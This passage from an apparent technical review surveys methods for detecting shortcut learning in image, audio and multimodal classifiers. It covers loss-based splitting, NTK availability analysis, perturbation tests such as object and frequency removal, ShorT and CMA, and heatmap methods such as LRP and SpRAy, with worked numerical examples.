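Overconfidence in a network's intermediate layers can also signal that it relies on a shortcut. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that this signal was clear in ResNet-18 but noticeably weaker in DenseNet-121, a larger network, when the validation data balanced the shortcut across classes. The signal was much stronger in both networks when the validation data had the same correlation as the training data. The paper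 attributes the difference to using balanced validation data to decide when to stop training, which kept the larger network from becoming fully dependent on the shortcut. If so, the weaker signal accurately reflected less reliance on the shortcut.

ShortcutProbe (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) looks for what a network's mistakes have in common with its correct answers. It uses a probe set of held-out samples, preferably ones on which the network is confident. For the class "waterbird", it collects the samples that the network labels "waterbird", whether correctly or not. Anything these samples share that leads to the prediction cannot define the class, since some of them are landbirds.

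To find it, the method learns a matrix A with K columns and projects each embedding v (the list of D numbers that the network computes before its last layer) onto the space that these columns span:

s = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv

It adjusts A so that the network's last layer still predicts "waterbird" from s alone, while s stays close to v. For a typical ResNet-50, D is 2,048, so with K = 10 there are only 20,480 numbers to learn. Zheng and colleagues then retrain the last layer to do well on the probe samples and badly on the projections s.

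This method relies less on training speed than SPARE or LfF does, but it still needs examples where the shortcut fails. If every waterbird in the probe set has a signature and no landbird does, a network that relies on signatures makes no mistakes, so there are no errors to compare with correct predictions. The projection could also pick up a relevant feature, such as a long neck, which might be good evidence for "waterbird" even if it led the network to misclassify a long-necked landbird. The output is a set of unnamed directions, so a person cannot easily tell whether they represent shortcuts or relevant features.

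Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, developed a detector for a shortcut that matches the class label in every training example. They added a spike to the first point of every positive training series and left the negative series and the test data unchanged. On GunPoint, a dataset of human movement recordings, this lowered a ResNet's accuracy from 90% to 49%. They tried the same change on 40 datasets and kept the 24 in which it clearly harmed performance.

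Their score uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which measures how much a small change at each time step would alter the loss. They average this gradient over a class's samples, take its absolute value at each step, and divide the largest value by the sum over all steps. A GunPoint series has 150 steps, so a gradient spread evenly across them would score about 0.007. The positive class scored 0.036 before they added the spike and 0.218 after.

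With a threshold of 0.15, the score flagged the right class in 19 of the 24 altered datasets (79%) and raised no alarm on the 24 originals. In four of the altered datasets it also flagged the negative class, which had no spike. These results need some caution:

- The threshold is only just above the highest score in an unaltered dataset, 0.146 for ItalyPowerDemand. That dataset has just 24 time steps, so even an ordinary peak makes up a large share of the total. A threshold that suits series of one length may not suit another.
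- The spike was always in the same place. If it moved from sample to sample, averaging would spread it over many time steps.
- Ibarra and colleagues left out the 16 datasets in which the spike did no clear harm. These would have shown whether the score stays low when a spurious correlation is present but the network ignores it, as the audio classifier apparently ignored the clock.

### Is the shortcut always the easier feature?

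Nam and colleagues infer from networks' use of colour that it is easier to learn than shape. Testing the assumption requires measuring how easily a feature is learned separately from whether networks use it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2024) took a step towards this by distinguishing a feature's predictivity, how well it matches the label, from its availability, how readily a network learns it. They used synthetic images, in which they could change a feature's availability by changing how much of the picture it took up. In these terms, the first assumption is that a network can use a shortcut instead of a more predictive feature because the shortcut is more available.

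Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, extend this idea to realistic data with the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For every pair of training samples, the kernel measures how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. It decomposes into independent patterns of output, each with an eigenvalue λ. The error in each pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time. When ηt is 0.5, a pattern with λ = 10 has less than 1% of its error left, while one with λ = 1 still has 61%.

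Lim and colleagues prove that, for a linear network trained on clustered data, the patterns that belong to large clusters have large eigenvalues. If most pictures of waterbirds show them on water, those pictures form a large cluster, and the network learns it quickly. Large clusters keep their advantage after training. In their formula for clusters at right angles to one another, a cluster's final weight is πm / (σ² + πm²), where π is its share of the data, m is its distance from the origin and σ² is the average variance within clusters.

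Suppose two clusters have m = 1, and one contains 45% of the data and the other 5%. If the variance is 1, their weights are 0.31 and 0.048, so the large cluster has more than six times the weight of the small one. If the variance is 0.01, the weights are almost equal, at 0.98 and 0.83. The network therefore continues to favour the large cluster mainly when samples within clusters vary a lot, as they do in real photographs.

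The two clusters in this example are equally far from the origin, so neither has a stronger signal in any single sample. The large one dominates only because it has more samples. This fits a caveat from Steinmann and colleagues, apparently based on work by Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), that models can learn a shortcut even when it is not inherently easier to learn. The detectors depend on the network learning the shortcut sooner on this particular dataset, which group sizes alone can cause.

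The analysis supports using early training as a signal, but not in every case. Lim and colleagues point out that m has opposite effects on learning speed and final weight. A faint feature that appears in many samples may be learned slowly and still strongly influence the decision boundary. A detector that looks only at the first two epochs could miss it.

They also measured availability, as the match between a set of labels and the patterns the kernel learns fastest, in a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA. On both datasets, the shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels. But Lim and colleagues had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so this result is less surprising. They also found that availability can fail to reveal a shortcut when a stronger one dominates the true label. This is a problem for datasets like UrbanCars, where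 finding the most obvious shortcut does not rule out a second.

### Perfect shortcuts leave nothing to separate

The second assumption fails completely with a perfect shortcut, such as a signature on every waterbird picture and no landbird picture. In LfF, the biased network then has almost no loss on any sample, so its loss no longer separates one group from another. In FACTS, the biased network gives every waterbird about the same high probability, so the variance within the class is close to zero.

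This failure is more serious given Yang and colleagues' formula, in which the spurious feature's contribution grows with the difference between its counts in the two classes. For a given class, that difference is largest when every sample of that class has the feature and no sample of the other does. Networks should therefore learn perfect shortcuts especially fast, but splitting methods cannot find them. Very weak correlations are also hard to detect, because the groups' outputs hardly differ. The methods work best on correlations that are strong but have enough exceptions to form a recognisable group.

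One of Nam and colleagues' experiments seems to contradict this. The training set of their six-action dataset, BAR, contains only typical combinations of action and place, such as climbing on a rock wall or pole vaulting against the sky. The test set contains untypical ones. Even so, LfF raised average test accuracy from 51.9% to 63.0%. It probably gave more weight to pictures in which the place was hard to see, so that the second network had to rely more on the action itself. This is possible because photographs vary, but it would not work for an identical signature in the same corner of every picture.

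### Hard and mislabelled samples

Methods that use mistakes or high losses to find minority samples also find samples that are difficult for other reasons. A waterbird half hidden by reeds may have a high loss even though it is on water. The biased network also cannot distinguish a landbird on land mislabeled "waterbird" from a minority sample, because in both cases the background contradicts the label.

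When the minority group is small, even a low rate of label errors can account for much of what a detector flags. The Waterbirds training set has 4,555 majority and 240 minority images. If 1% of its labels were flipped at random, a detector that flagged every image whose background contradicted its label would flag about 238 real minority images and 46 mislabelled ones. If 5% were flipped, it would flag about 228 of each.

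The two problems are so close that the same loss, generalised cross-entropy, has been used for both. Zhang and Sabuncu designed it to reduce the influence of samples to whose labels the network assigns a low probability, because those labels are often wrong. In one version, a sample has no effect on training while the probability of its label is below 0.5. Nam and colleagues use the same loss to find such samples, then give them more weight in the second network. This corrects the bias if the samples are birds on unusual backgrounds, but if they are mislabelled, the second network learns the errors.

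Nam and colleagues compare their loss curves with earlier findings on noisy labels, where networks also learn the regular samples first. The loss alone cannot distinguish images that contradict the shortcut from mislabelled ones. Grouping the flagged images by content, as FACTS does, should help, because randomly mislabelled images have no common background. It would help less with systematic errors like the mislabelled landbirds in Waterbirds, which may well form their own group.

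## Perturbation: changing the input and measuring the effect

Perturbation methods create exceptions to a shortcut, so they can be used when a signature appears on every waterbird picture and detectors that look for existing exceptions would find none. A tester erases the signatures, runs the trained model on the edited pictures and compares its predictions with those for the originals. A changed prediction suggests that the model was using the signature.

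Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, tested networks this way on a shortcut that perfectly predicted the class. They added a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels to the training images of four standard datasets, and the patch's position indicated the class. The networks were almost always right on test images with the patch and did much worse on images without it. Accuracy fell least for convolutional networks and most for vision transformers, which relate distant parts of an image to one another. A high learning rate made the drop larger. Suhail and Sethi knew exactly what to remove because they had planted the patch, but a tester in a hospital usually doesn't know what the shortcut is.

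### Measuring the effect

Let f(x) be the model's prediction for a sample x, x′ the same sample after the edit, and y the label, which the edit must leave unchanged. For n samples, the two usual measures are:

accuracy drop = [(number with f(x) = y) − (number with f(x′) = y)] / n

flip rate = (number with f(x′) ≠ f(x)) / n

Suppose a bird classifier is right on 90 of 100 photographs. The tester swaps land and water backgrounds, and the classifier now gets 12 of those 90 wrong but 8 of the other ten right. Accuracy falls by 4 points, from 90% to 86%, although 20% of the predictions have flipped. The accuracy drop is the share of right-to-wrong flips minus the share of wrong-to-right flips, so the two can cancel out. The flip rate adds them, along with any flips from one wrong answer to another. Measuring the flip rate also requires no labels, as long as the tester is sure the edit hasn't changed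 the right answer.

The kind of edit also affects what the test can detect. If the tester blanks out the background, a model that uses both bird and background may still get the answer from the bird. Swapping in a background associated with a different class makes the two features conflict, which can reveal weaker reliance on the background. Removing the suspected feature shows whether it is necessary for the prediction, and removing everything else shows whether it is sufficient.

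### Changes chosen by an expert

Sturm's "method of irrelevant transformations", as Steinmann and colleagues describe it, alters recordings in ways that should not matter to a music system, such as equalising them slightly or cropping an irrelevant part. If performance changes, the system depends on something other than the musical content. Chettri used a similar approach for voice-spoofing detectors, which are meant to tell genuine speech from synthetic or replayed speech. The tester adds or removes an artifact that is irrelevant to whether a voice is genuine, then compares performance on the original and altered data.

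Silence is one such artifact. A detector can be biased if silence is distributed differently in genuine and spoofed recordings, a point that *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) credits to Chettri and colleagues. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) traces part of the difference to speech synthesis, since most text-to-speech programs leave proportionally less silence than real speakers do. An attacker can exploit the bias by adding silence to the start and end of a fake recording.

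Even a simple edit can change more than one thing. In the same paper, cutting the silence out of a recording changes the proportion of silence but also removes whatever the silent parts contain, such as background noise, so a drop in performance could come from either change. The researchers therefore also masked the silent parts or the speech to study the effect of what the silence contains.

*All I Hear is Noise* (2026) applies the opposite test to several clinical speech datasets, keeping only material that should be useless. It compares results on full recordings with those on the first second alone and on the segments without speech, and it also compares raw with denoised audio. The paper cites an earlier finding that classifiers detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent portions of recordings in the widely used Pitt corpus. This reveals a spurious correlation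 in the data, but a classifier with access to the speech might not use it. To find out whether it does, a tester still has to alter the silence in full recordings and measure the effect.

### Removing objects from pictures

Editing by hand is slow, and images are harder to edit convincingly than audio. *Towards Causal VQA* (Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz, 2019) automated the editing for visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about a picture. Removing a person from the picture, for example, should not change the answer to a question about the colour of a surfboard.

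Their program first lists the objects in the picture, using outlines that people had already drawn for 80 categories. It then excludes from removal every object that the question or answer mentions. For this step, Agarwal and colleagues had to compile a long list of synonyms, because "biker", "she" and "child" all refer to the category "person". The program also excludes objects that cover 10% or more of the picture or overlap too much with an object in the question. Finally, a generative network fills in the area behind the removed object. People wrote the rules for what counts as irrelevant, which is presumably why Steinmann and colleagues call the method semi-automated.

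Agarwal and colleagues tested three models on more than 100,000 edited examples. The last row of the table gives the accuracy drop in percentage points, which can be calculated from the two kinds of flip above it. All other rows are percentages.

| | Simple network | Attention-based | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original pictures | 60.2 | 70.3 | 66.0 |
| Predictions flipped | 17.9 | 7.9 | 6.5 |
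| Right to wrong | 7.4 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Wrong to right | 6.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Wrong to another wrong answer | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Accuracy drop | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The edits changed more than one in six of the simple network's answers but hardly changed its accuracy. The compositional model, which breaks a question into steps, was the most consistent of the three, although the attention-based model was more accurate. These models are old, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems, but changed answers can cancel out in any model's accuracy score.

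Agarwal and colleagues argue that the wrong-to-right flips are too common to be noise from the editing. If an edit just made the simple network choose randomly among its 3,000 possible answers, a wrong answer would become right in about 0.013% of cases, but they observed 6.9%. This comparison is weaker than it looks because many questions have only a few plausible answers, and for a yes-or-no question almost any change to a wrong answer makes it right. Their check with human judges is better evidence. Three people judged each of about 4,960 edited examples, which the team had selected using the models' inconsistent answers, and in 91% of cases all three agreed that the original answer still held.

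A second test removed one of the objects that the question asked the model to count, so the answer should have fallen by one. In all three models, about 80% of predictions did not. This mostly reflects poor counting. For example, a model that answers "two" for three zebras, and "two" again after one is removed, is right the second time, but its answer still counts as flipped because it did not fall by one.

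### Removing frequencies

The fully automated method needs no list of objects. Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies and directions, and a Fourier transform calculates how much of each the image contains. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, searched for small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a class:

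1. Remove one frequency from all test images of a class and record how much the network's loss rises.
2. Repeat this for every frequency and rank the frequencies by the rise in loss.
3. Keep the top 5% for that class and delete the other 95% from every test image, including those of other classes.
4. Measure the true positive rate (the share of the class that the network still recognises) and the false positive rate (the share of other images that it now assigns to the class).

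Wang and colleagues treat a class as having a frequency shortcut when its true positive and false positive rates on the filtered images are both high. They tested the method with a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes. The network recognised 96% of the zebras in the original images and 80% in the filtered ones, while its false positive rate for "zebra" rose from 0.2% to 11.8%. It recognised 54% of the container ships in the filtered images, and the false positive rate for that class rose from 1.3% to 18.9%. The network also classified a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra with high confidence.

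It's less clear that the stripes are a shortcut in the sense used here, because they are a reasonable way to recognise a zebra. As further evidence of a shortcut, Wang and colleagues report that the network classified only 3% of horse pictures as "zebra". They had paired horses with the zebra class because the shapes are similar, so they see this as poor generalisation, but most people would consider it correct not to label a horse a zebra. The method shows which frequencies are enough for a prediction, but not whether they are relevant.

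Testing every frequency separately takes a long time and can miss frequencies that matter only in combination. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) search over groups of frequencies instead. They divide the spectrum into large blocks, keep a random 60% of them and measure the loss for each class. After trying many combinations, they take the best ones, divide them into smaller blocks and repeat. After six rounds, about 5% of the spectrum remains (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the search took about 220 hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 8,500 hours for the older method.

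The two methods gave quite different results for the same type of network on the same ten classes. The table lists the true positive rate when only the selected frequencies remain.

| Class | One frequency at a time (2023) | Search over groups (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Wagon | 0 | 0 |
| Hummingbird | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Siamese cat | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Ox | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Golden retriever | 0.02 | 0.26 |
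| Frog | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Zebra | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Container ship | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Trailer truck | 0.06 | 0.50 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the older method found two strong shortcuts and the newer one found six. On the full ImageNet, strong cases were rare. A ResNet-18 had 22 classes with a rate above 0.5 and one above 0.9. CCT, a compact transformer, had 142 classes above 0.5 and three above 0.9.

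Relying on these frequencies did not always hurt performance. In the 2025 tests, all four networks generally did better on the shortcut classes than on the others when the pictures kept their texture, even after blur or noise. They did worse on the shortcut classes when the texture changed, as in cartoons, paintings and other renditions. A test set of blurred or noisy photographs could therefore make a network that relies on these frequencies look robust.

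### Changing what a model encodes

Some attributes aren't confined to one part of the input that a tester could remove. A patient's age, for example, affects the bones, heart and lungs in a chest X-ray, and no simple edit would make the patient look 20 years younger. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) instead vary how much information about age a network encodes. Their method, ShorT, has three parts.

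The first part measures how much information about age the network encodes. After a network has been trained to detect a disease, its weights are frozen and a simple predictor is trained to estimate age from its last internal layer. For three chest X-ray tasks, the estimates were off by 11.3 to 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the mean age every time and 6.4 years for a network trained directly on age. The disease networks had therefore learned something about age without being trained to predict it.

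The second part changes how strongly the network encodes age. Brown and colleagues retrained the network with an extra output that predicts age and multiplied that output's effect on the shared layers by a chosen factor. A positive factor strengthens the encoding of age in the shared layers, and a negative factor weakens it. They trained 125 models per task, using 25 factors with five random starts each.

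In the third part, Brown and colleagues measure each model's fairness. They fit one curve for how the true positive rate changes with age and another for the false positive rate, then average the absolute slopes to get s, called separation. Over Δa years, performance changes by a factor of about e^(sΔa), so s = 0.02 means a change of about 22% per decade. They conclude that there is a shortcut if the models that encode age more strongly are also systematically less fair.

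They tested this on effusion (fluid around the lungs) with three versions of the training data. In the original data, patients with effusion were about three years older on average. By leaving out selected patients, the team increased the gap to 11 years in a biased version and roughly removed it in a balanced one. They also tested race in detecting cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and age in recognizing acne.

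| Task | Attribute | Rank correlation | p-value | Shortcut found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | Age | −0.224 | 0.016 | Yes |
| Effusion, biased data | Age | −0.668 | < 0.001 | Yes |
| Effusion, balanced data | Age | 0.116 | 0.218 | No |
| Cardiomegaly | Race | 0.469 | < 0.001 | Yes |
| Acne | Age | −0.177 | 0.075 | No |

For age, a negative correlation indicates a shortcut, because a larger error in estimating age means weaker encoding. For race, a higher value of the measure means stronger encoding, so a positive correlation indicates a shortcut.

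The biased and balanced versions are the best evidence that ShorT works, since the result changed as it should. They also show that encoding an attribute is different from using it. Brown and colleagues compared models that estimated age about equally well, with errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years, so measuring only the encoding would not have distinguished them. Models trained on balanced data had an average separation of 0.0016, or a 1.6% difference in performance per decade, while those trained on biased data had 0.0384, or 47%.

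The acne result is less certain. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the other patients, the network encoded age strongly, and its performance varied a lot with age. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut is probably not the main cause, and that acne may, for example, look different in older patients. But the data don't clearly show that acne differs from effusion. The correlation of −0.177 for acne is close to the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut for effusion, although the two results fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 significance threshold.

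ShorT also uses its own definition of a shortcut. Age is a real risk factor for many diseases, so Brown and colleagues count its effect as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving performance. The test indicates whether a shortcut is present but not how strong it is, and it requires retraining the model many times.

### Finding unusual reliance on images or text

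Some classifiers take both an image and a text, such as an X-ray with a written report. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, present a method called counterfactual modality attribution (CMA), which needs only a classifier's scores and not its internal parameters. Generative models propose small changes to the image and the text until the prediction changes. CMA then scores all four combinations of original and edited inputs. The score v is the log-odds of the original prediction, which is positive when the classifier considers that prediction more likely than not. The contributions are:

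- Image: v(original image, edited text) − v(both edited)
- Text: v(edited image, original text) − v(both edited)
- Interaction: v(both original) − v(original image, edited text) − v(edited image, original text) + v(both edited)

Suppose a classifier labels an X-ray "abnormal" because of a hospital's mark in the image. The score might be 4 for the original image-text pair, 3 with only the text edited, −1.5 with only the image edited and −2 with both edited. The image then contributes 5 of the total change of 6 (83%), the text 0.5 and their interaction 0.5.

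The X-ray may well be the best evidence, so a large image contribution isn't suspicious in itself. CMA therefore compares the three contributions with those for a reference set of inputs and flags predictions with an unusual pattern. Hasić and colleagues tested it with planted shortcuts. In a dataset of digits paired with text, a small corner marker indicated the digit 0 in 2% of inputs, and a line naming a site revealed the label in another 2%. In OpenI, a set of chest X-rays with reports, a hospital mark indicated "abnormal" in 6% of studies. They then tested inputs in which the shortcut indicated the wrong answer and the classifier gave that answer. The table gives the percentage of inputs flagged at three review thresholds. A higher threshold flags more inputs.

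| Inputs | Threshold 5% | Threshold 10% | Threshold 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no shortcut (false alarms) | 0 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Digits, corner marker | 86.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Digits, site line | 61.9 | 73.8 | 81.0 |
| X-rays, no shortcut (false alarms) | 0 | 0 | 6.7 |
| X-rays, hospital mark | 93.3 | 100 | 100 |

The test groups were very small, with at most 15 inputs each for the digits and 10 for the X-rays. A method that raises no false alarms on 15 inputs could still have a false-alarm rate of almost one in five.

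Hasić and colleagues also compared CMA with six other attribution methods, using the same reference inputs and the same measure of unusualness. They report the AUROC, the probability that a random shortcut case ranks as more unusual than a random normal one. CMA scored 0.987 on digits and 1.000 on X-rays. InterSHAP, an earlier method that also separates image, text and interaction, scored 0.985 and 1.000, so the generated edits added almost nothing to detection. CMA's advantage is in locating the shortcut, which InterSHAP does not do. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the edited region and the planted mark was 0.97 for digits and 0.84 for X-rays, while the best other method reached 0.56 and 0.15.

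### The tester must first suspect the feature

Steinmann and colleagues object that perturbation methods generally require an expert who knows which changes are worth trying. For example, someone has to notice a signature before they can test the effect of erasing it.

A broader change can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought of beforehand. The clinical speech tests, for example, remove only the speech, so they can reveal a difference in microphones, rooms or background hum. However, the result doesn't show which of these is responsible.

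Another response is to automate the search, but each method covers only certain kinds of shortcut. A search over frequencies works well for textures and other patterns that repeat across an image, but poorly for a small signature in one corner, because a sharp local mark spreads over much of the spectrum. CMA can find such a mark, but only if relying on it is unusual. If half of the reference X-rays had the hospital mark, a prediction based on it would look typical. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that common shortcuts can escape detection for this reason. CMA also takes 45 to 71 seconds per input, so searching a large dataset would be slow.

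### The altered input may only be strange

A model's prediction can change because the edit removed a shortcut or because the edited input is unlike anything in its training data. This ambiguity is probably the most serious problem for perturbation methods. For example, covering the background with a grey rectangle removes the water, but the rectangle itself may change the prediction. Human judges can't fully rule this out, because a network may react to faint traces of editing that people overlook. The judges in Agarwal and colleagues' study confirmed that the answers were still right, but this doesn't show that the edited pictures still resembled the models' training data.

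The frequency tests have a version of this problem. Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that a ResNet-18 trained on images with altered textures recognised 98% of Siamese cats from 5% of the frequencies, but also labelled 55% of the other filtered images "Siamese cat". The frequencies may contain a shortcut for the class, as they conclude, or the network may tend to call any picture with this kind of damage a Siamese cat. The 2025 version of the test uses only the true positive rate, which makes these explanations harder to tell apart. Its strongest case in ImageNet was "window screen", which a ResNet-18 recognised in 66% of the original pictures and 94% of the filtered ones. Pictures with only a few frequencies left tend to have repeating stripes or grids, so the filter may have made the pictures look more like window screens.

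Testers can reduce this problem in several ways. They can remove the same feature by different methods, as in the experiments that both cut and masked silence, and trust a result more if it holds for each. CMA adds noise to an edited image, reconstructs it several times and accepts the edit only if the new prediction stays the same. This rules out some fragile edits, but Hasić and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee a medically valid image. ShorT avoids strange inputs because it doesn't alter the X-rays, but removing information about age from a network may also remove signs of disease that are related to age.

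It would also help to run a control edit, using the same program to remove an equally large piece of empty sky. Suppose removing a person flips 18% of the answers. If the control flips 5%, removing the person accounts for roughly 13 percentage points. If the control flips 17%, the test has mostly measured the effect of editing.

### A second shortcut can hide the first

Suppose every waterbird picture has both a signature and a water background, and a model predicts "waterbird" whenever either one is present. Erasing only the signature or replacing only the water doesn't change the prediction, because the other cue remains. A tester who tries one edit at a time measures a flip rate of zero for both and wrongly concludes that the model doesn't use shortcuts, even though it relies on them entirely.

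The closest evidence for this effect in real networks comes from the two frequency methods. Removing single frequencies revealed almost nothing for airliners (0.08), while searching over groups of frequencies revealed a set that was enough to recognise 88% of them. The comparison is indirect, because those frequencies may together form one texture rather than two separate shortcuts. But it shows that a feature can look unimportant when tested alone and still be part of a set that is enough for the prediction.

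The obvious remedy is to remove features in combination. In the example, removing both the signature and the water would flip every prediction. CMA's interaction formula also reveals the overlap. If v is 1 for "waterbird" and 0 otherwise, v is 1 with either feature alone or both together, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A negative value means that the features can substitute for each other. CMA calculates this only between image and text, so it would not separate two marks in the same X-ray. The number of tests also grows quickly, with 45 pairs for ten suspected features and 1,023 combinations in all.

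Keeping one feature at a time takes fewer tests. The model would still answer "waterbird" for a picture with only the signature or only the water, so two tests would expose both shortcuts. But such pictures are even stranger than ones with a single feature removed, which worsens the problem of unnatural inputs.

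## Explanation by heatmap: seeing which parts of the input count

An attribution heatmap scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to one prediction, so it can point a tester to a shortcut that nobody suspected. Showing the scores as colours over a photograph lets a person check whether the answer "waterbird" came from the bird or from something else.

The simplest heatmaps use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) object that gradients describe the model's sensitivity but don't explain the output it gave. They use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides that output among the pixels.

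### Passing relevance back through the layers

LRP starts with the model's output f(x), such as its score for "waterbird", and works backwards. If R_j is the relevance of neuron j in one layer, neuron i in the layer below receives:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j) · R_j

Here z_ij is the amount that neuron i contributed to neuron j, typically neuron i's activation times the weight of the connection. The fraction is neuron i's share of the total that neuron j received.

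Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, "bird" and "water", and an output of 10. Hidden neuron A supplies 6 of the 10 and hidden neuron B supplies 4.

| | Relevance of the neuron | Contribution from bird | Contribution from water | Relevance passed to bird | Relevance passed to water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Neuron B | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | | | 5 | 5 |

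The two inputs get 5 points each, which add up to the output. The totals always match because the fractions for each neuron sum to 1, so the rule passes on exactly that neuron's relevance. Repeating the step down to the pixels gives the conservation property, Σ_p R_p = f(x).

Conservation doesn't prove that the shares are right, because a rule that gave all 10 points to the bird would also satisfy it. The proportional rule can also exaggerate scores when contributions nearly cancel. If one input adds 5 to a neuron and another adds −4.9, their sum is 0.1 and the fractions are 50 and −49, so both inputs get very large scores although together they added almost nothing. LRP has several versions of the rule, and the map depends on which one the user chooses.

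Negative scores are often informative. Delzer and Bender, in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network to recognise smiles in photographs whose watermark was usually bolder when the person smiled. For one unsmiling face, the mouth counted towards "not smiling" and the bold watermark counted against it.

### A copyright tag on horse photographs

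Lapuschkin and colleagues used PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs, to compare a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small patches of the image statistically. Both did well on horses by the usual test. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one, and apparently nobody had noticed.

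The heatmap suggested that the Fisher vector classifier was relying on the tag, and the team confirmed this by editing images. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures considerably weakened that classifier's decision but barely changed the neural network's. When the team pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer switched from "car" to "horse".

Finding the tag this way depends partly on chance. With tags on a fifth of the horse pictures, someone who opens three random heatmaps has about an even chance of seeing no tag. If only 1% of the pictures had one, they would need to inspect about 300 heatmaps to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

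### From thousands of heatmaps to a few groups

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the same paper, is a heatmap-clustering method. It sorts heatmaps instead of photographs, so that pictures end up together when the model classified them for similar reasons:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, which speeds up the analysis and makes it statistically easier.
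3. Build a graph that links each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and apply spectral clustering to the graph.
4. Look for a large jump between successive eigenvalues of the graph, which indicates how many well-separated groups there are.
5. Show a person the groups, so that they can decide which ones reflect a legitimate way of recognising the class.

Delzer and Bender give the mathematics of the third and fourth steps. The similarity of heatmaps h_i and h_j can be defined as s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²) if either is among the other's nearest neighbours, and zero otherwise. If S is the matrix of these similarities and D is the diagonal matrix of each heatmap's total similarity, the graph Laplacian is L = I − D⁻¹S.

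Suppose two heatmaps highlight a tag and two highlight a horse, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.05 between heatmaps from different pairs. Each heatmap then has a total similarity of 1.1 to the others, and the eigenvalues of L are 0, 0.18, 1.91 and 1.91. The first two are small and the third is much larger, so there are two groups. The eigenvectors for the two small eigenvalues give each heatmap two coordinates, which an ordinary clustering algorithm can use to sort the heatmaps. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) also visualizes the coordinates by projecting them onto a plane with t-SNE or UMAP, two methods designed to keep similar points close together.

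For the horse class, SpRAy produced four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of the sport. In the other two, it relied on the copyright tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. The same shortcut formed two groups because the tag's position in the frame changed, so the number of groups isn't the number of shortcuts. A person still has to decide whether hurdles are an acceptable sign of a horse.

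SpRAy also found a group of aeroplane heatmaps that highlighted the padded borders of the photographs, a pattern the team had missed when they went through heatmaps of all 20 classes by hand. They had added the padding because their neural network needed square inputs, and for aeroplanes it was mostly plain blue sky. Changing the kind of padding strongly affected the network's output. This is better evidence for clustering than the horse example, where single heatmaps had already exposed the tag, but it is only one case and doesn't show how many shortcuts SpRAy missed.

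### Other ways to judge which pixels matter

Carter and colleagues (2021) look for sufficient input subsets, which are small sets of pixels from which a model still gives the same answer with, say, 90% confidence. An algorithm finds them by masking the pixels that the prediction depends on least. If people can't recognise anything in the remaining pixels, the model probably didn't need the object. Carter and colleagues found classifiers of small images that stayed confident with 95% of the picture masked. Like the frequency tests, the method can mislead because the altered pictures are so unusual.

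*Spuriosity Rankings*, by Moayeri and colleagues, uses an adversarially trained network, which is one trained on images altered to cause mistakes. Such networks tend to give heatmaps that follow recognisable objects and textures. A person looks at heatmaps for the images that most strongly activate one neuron, and decides whether the neuron responds to the object or to something spurious. The method then ranks all images in the class by how strongly they activate that neuron, so one judgement covers thousands of images. But the heatmaps describe the adversarially trained network, so a tester still has to check whether the model being audited uses the same feature.

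Szyc and colleagues replace human judgment with a measurement, the share of salient pixels that fall inside a box drawn around the object. A low share suggests that the model relied on the surroundings. The share should be compared with the fraction of the picture the box covers, because a box covering 30% of the picture would contain about 30% of the salient pixels if they were scattered at random. The measure also treats everything inside the box as part of the object, including the water around a swimming duck or a ruler lying across a mole.

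### Testing heatmaps with planted shortcuts

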